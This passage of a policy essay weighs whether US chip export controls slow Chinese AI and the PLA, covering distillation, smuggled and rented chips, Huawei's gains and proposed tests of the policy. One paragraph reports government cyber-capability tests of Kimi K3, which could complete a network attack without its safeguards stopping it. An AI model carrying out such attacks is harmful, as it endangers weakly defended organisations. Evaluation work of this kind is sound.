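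Distillation makes the effect of the chip restrictions harder to judge. If American companies get better at blocking it, Chinese models will fall further behind even with no change in China's chip supply. Distillation also involves its own delay, because nobody can copy a model before its developer makes it available.

Better methods have also made up for missing chips. Critics of the controls at Chatham House point to DeepSeek's savings in memory and its use of synthetic data. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified to Congress in 2026 that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack computing power. But American companies can use any method that a Chinese developer publishes, so better methods don't necessarily shorten China's lag.

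China has also got around the restrictions by renting and smuggling chips. Hindustan Times cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled ones a further fifth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled share at about a third at the end of 2025. The measured lag therefore reflects restrictions that China has partly evaded, and is weak evidence of what strict ones would do. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have also built up large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. Such stockpiles delay the restrictions' effect, as DeepSeek's older Nvidia chips probably did in 2025.

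The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a baseline from before the controls. BIS issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, and Epoch's seven-month average starts in 2023, so it cannot show whether the controls lengthened the lag. Without the controls, China might still have trailed by seven months, or it might have caught up by 2025.

### What is known about the PLA

No public source records when PLA units started using particular AI systems, how well those systems work, or how adoption and performance have changed since 2022. Procurement notices record what units asked for, and patents record what some researchers tried.

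The limited evidence suggests that the restrictions have caused military buyers inconvenience and extra expense. One PLA institute had to reissue tenders, and Northwestern Polytechnical University paid roughly twice Nvidia's price for its H200s, which a university can afford when it wants only two chips.

Cyberattack is the closest thing to a military ability that anyone has measured in both countries' models. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten a recent Anthropic flagship in Arena's text ranking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after its release. They gave it 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned one into an attack that could run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for 20 on average.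 On a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on these tests than in Arena's rankings, which supports the view that popularity rankings understate the American lead. But it finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own. Moonshot planned to release the parameters within two weeks, which would let any PLA unit with enough chips run the model. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general ability by only about four months since January 2026.

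How much a lag in models delays the PLA depends on the use. A hacking unit can try a new model the day it downloads it, so if Chinese models are seven months late, the unit's new abilities may be too. A targeting system takes longer to field because engineers must connect it to sensors, test it and train officers to use it. If that takes three years, they can start with an older model and replace it later, so a seven-month lag may not delay the system. The restrictions are therefore more likely to have slowed Chinese cyber operations than weapons, though nobody has shown that they slowed either.

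### Does restriction speed up China's own chip industry?

Nvidia and David Sacks have long argued that refusing to sell chips to China gives Huawei customers it could not otherwise win, and makes American companies lose their influence over Chinese developers. Recent sales figures help their case. Park reports in *The Great Decoupling* that the research firm Bernstein projects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026, while Huawei's reaches about 50 per cent. Huawei expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

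The usual counterargument is that China would have tried to replace foreign chips even without the restrictions. Bresnick writes in his Perry World House article that Chinese leaders identified dependence on foreign chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, well before the 2022 rule, and still spend tens of billions of dollars to reduce it. They did not slow down when Washington relaxed its limits. Beijing told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers, and told chip factories to buy half of their tools from Chinese suppliers. In June 2026, five months after BIS began considering H200 licences, James (2026) reported in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that 80 per cent of the chips in the planned network would be Chinese. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, analysts at the Institute for Progress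 also expected H200 sales to do little to slow the effort.

The best reply is that this evidence came too late to test the argument. Once Washington has cut off supplies, Chinese leaders know that it can do so again, and a later offer of H200s can't restore their trust. So they would keep building a domestic industry after 2025 even if the American bans had convinced them to hurry. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei executive Eric Xu made much the same point in September 2026, saying that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but that buyers can count on getting them. It also reports that the 2025 ban on the H20 alarmed Beijing, which began pushing companies towards domestic chips while Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell.

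The timing suggests that some restrictions helped Huawei much more than others did. Nvidia still had 39 per cent of the market in 2024, after two years of controls, because it could sell the H20. Its share collapsed after the United States blocked that chip and Beijing responded. Nvidia may have lost more of the market from the ban on the H20, which was weak for training, than from the earlier bans on its best chips.

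Losing Nvidia's chips also gave Chinese programmers a reason to get Huawei's chips working. By 2026, DeepSeek had worked with them for more than a year and had published tools to help other developers use the chips. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, considers software the main obstacle but thinks it has shrunk in the past 18 months. These software gains will last even if US policy changes.

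However, more customers don't give Huawei more memory, and it already has more orders than it can fill. Epoch expects its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. So the restrictions have probably increased demand for Huawei's chips and improved their software, but they should increase its production only later, as the extra revenue pays for new capacity. Because that growth comes later, the restrictions are much easier to justify for someone who expects a crisis over Taiwan in the next few years than for someone who expects a rivalry lasting decades. The extra production would matter little for the PLA's own purchases, because Huawei already makes far more chips than the PLA seems to want.

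### Buying time, or controlling something other than chips

Bresnick wants stricter controls but calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". He thinks the United States should use that time to protect its forces against AI-enabled surveillance and to adopt new technology faster. If it does not, a delay of a few months achieves little.

Sacks, who defended H200 sales, has also said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's analysts estimate that the November 2026 rule on rented chips is worth about six months, if the Commerce Department enforces it. By Sacks's reasoning, that would be an important gain.

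Chatham House's experts propose relying less on the chip itself and more on limits on the total computing power someone can use for training, checks on who uses advanced AI through cloud services, and controls on what people can ask a model to do. IAPS also wants cloud companies to check their customers' identities and owners more carefully, according to the earlier ServerNews article. Limits on total computing power suit training because a frontier model needs a huge cluster however good the chips are. BIS has started to use such limits for data centres abroad.

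Controls on the questions users ask AI models would do much less against the PLA. They can work when users reach a model through an American company's service, but a PLA unit that downloads Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's V4 runs it on its own machines, where no foreign company sees the questions. Controls aimed only at military buyers have a similar weakness, because the PLA buys through ordinary distributors and can do much of its work on eight chips. These buyer controls cost American exporters very little, though, which is a good reason to keep them alongside limits on large clusters.

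### What a fair test would compare

Testing whether the restrictions work requires a prediction that could turn out wrong, and supporters have rarely made one. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better, so any Chinese lag would count as success. A useful prediction would give a number, for example that Chinese models will trail American ones by at least nine months on non-public tests at the end of 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach about nine months.

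The rule on rented chips offers the best chance so far to measure the effect of losing computing power. It will apply to existing data centres from February 2027, and it will hurt some developers more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Researchers could compare how long each company's next major model is delayed.

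Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on the same schedule K4 would be due in January 2027. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that K4 might slip to the middle of the year. If K4 arrives six months late and DeepSeek's next major model arrives two months late, the two months that both lost probably come from something that affected everyone, such as the crackdown on distillation. That would leave about four months of Moonshot's delay to attribute to the rule.

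That calculation assumes that the crackdown hurts both companies equally, which may not be true. Reuters' sources say that better safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot and partly explain why Zhipu has not released GLM-5.5. Chan suggested to VOA that the type of release delayed could indicate the cause. Blocking distillation should mostly delay the small updates between major versions, while a lack of rented chips should delay the big training runs behind flagship models. If Moonshot's updates arrive on time but K4 does not, the shortage of chips is the more likely explanation.

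Testing the military effect would require tracking the PLA's use of models as well as their release. CAISI and AISI could run the same cyber tests on every major Chinese open-weight model and publish the lag each time. For other uses, American intelligence agencies could record when the PLA first fields an ability and compare that date with when the US military first fielded it. They may already do this in secret. Outsiders could at least track prices, because effective restrictions should keep Nvidia chips much more expensive in China than elsewhere.

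These results would show that the policy had failed:

- Chinese models draw level with American ones on non-public tests, although China still has far less computing power and American companies have largely stopped distillation.
- Developers that lose their rented chips go on releasing major models on schedule.
- The PLA fields AI systems as early as the American military does, even though it uses older models.
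- Chinese buyers stop paying extra for Nvidia chips because Huawei can meet their needs, and nobody has found a delay in military AI that the restrictions caused.

A constantly changing policy would make the effect of the restrictions harder to measure. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares trading chip access for other concessions with strict enforcement, and its analysts expect something in between. Researchers would learn little about either policy from developers who rent chips for three months under a temporary licence and then lose them.

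In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable, Anthropic's best public model at the time, in early 2027. The head of Zhipu replied that it would not take that long. Musk's date implies a lag of seven to nine months, roughly what Epoch has measured since 2023. If Zhipu or another Chinese developer matches Fable on non-public tests before the end of 2026, the lag will have been no more than about six months.
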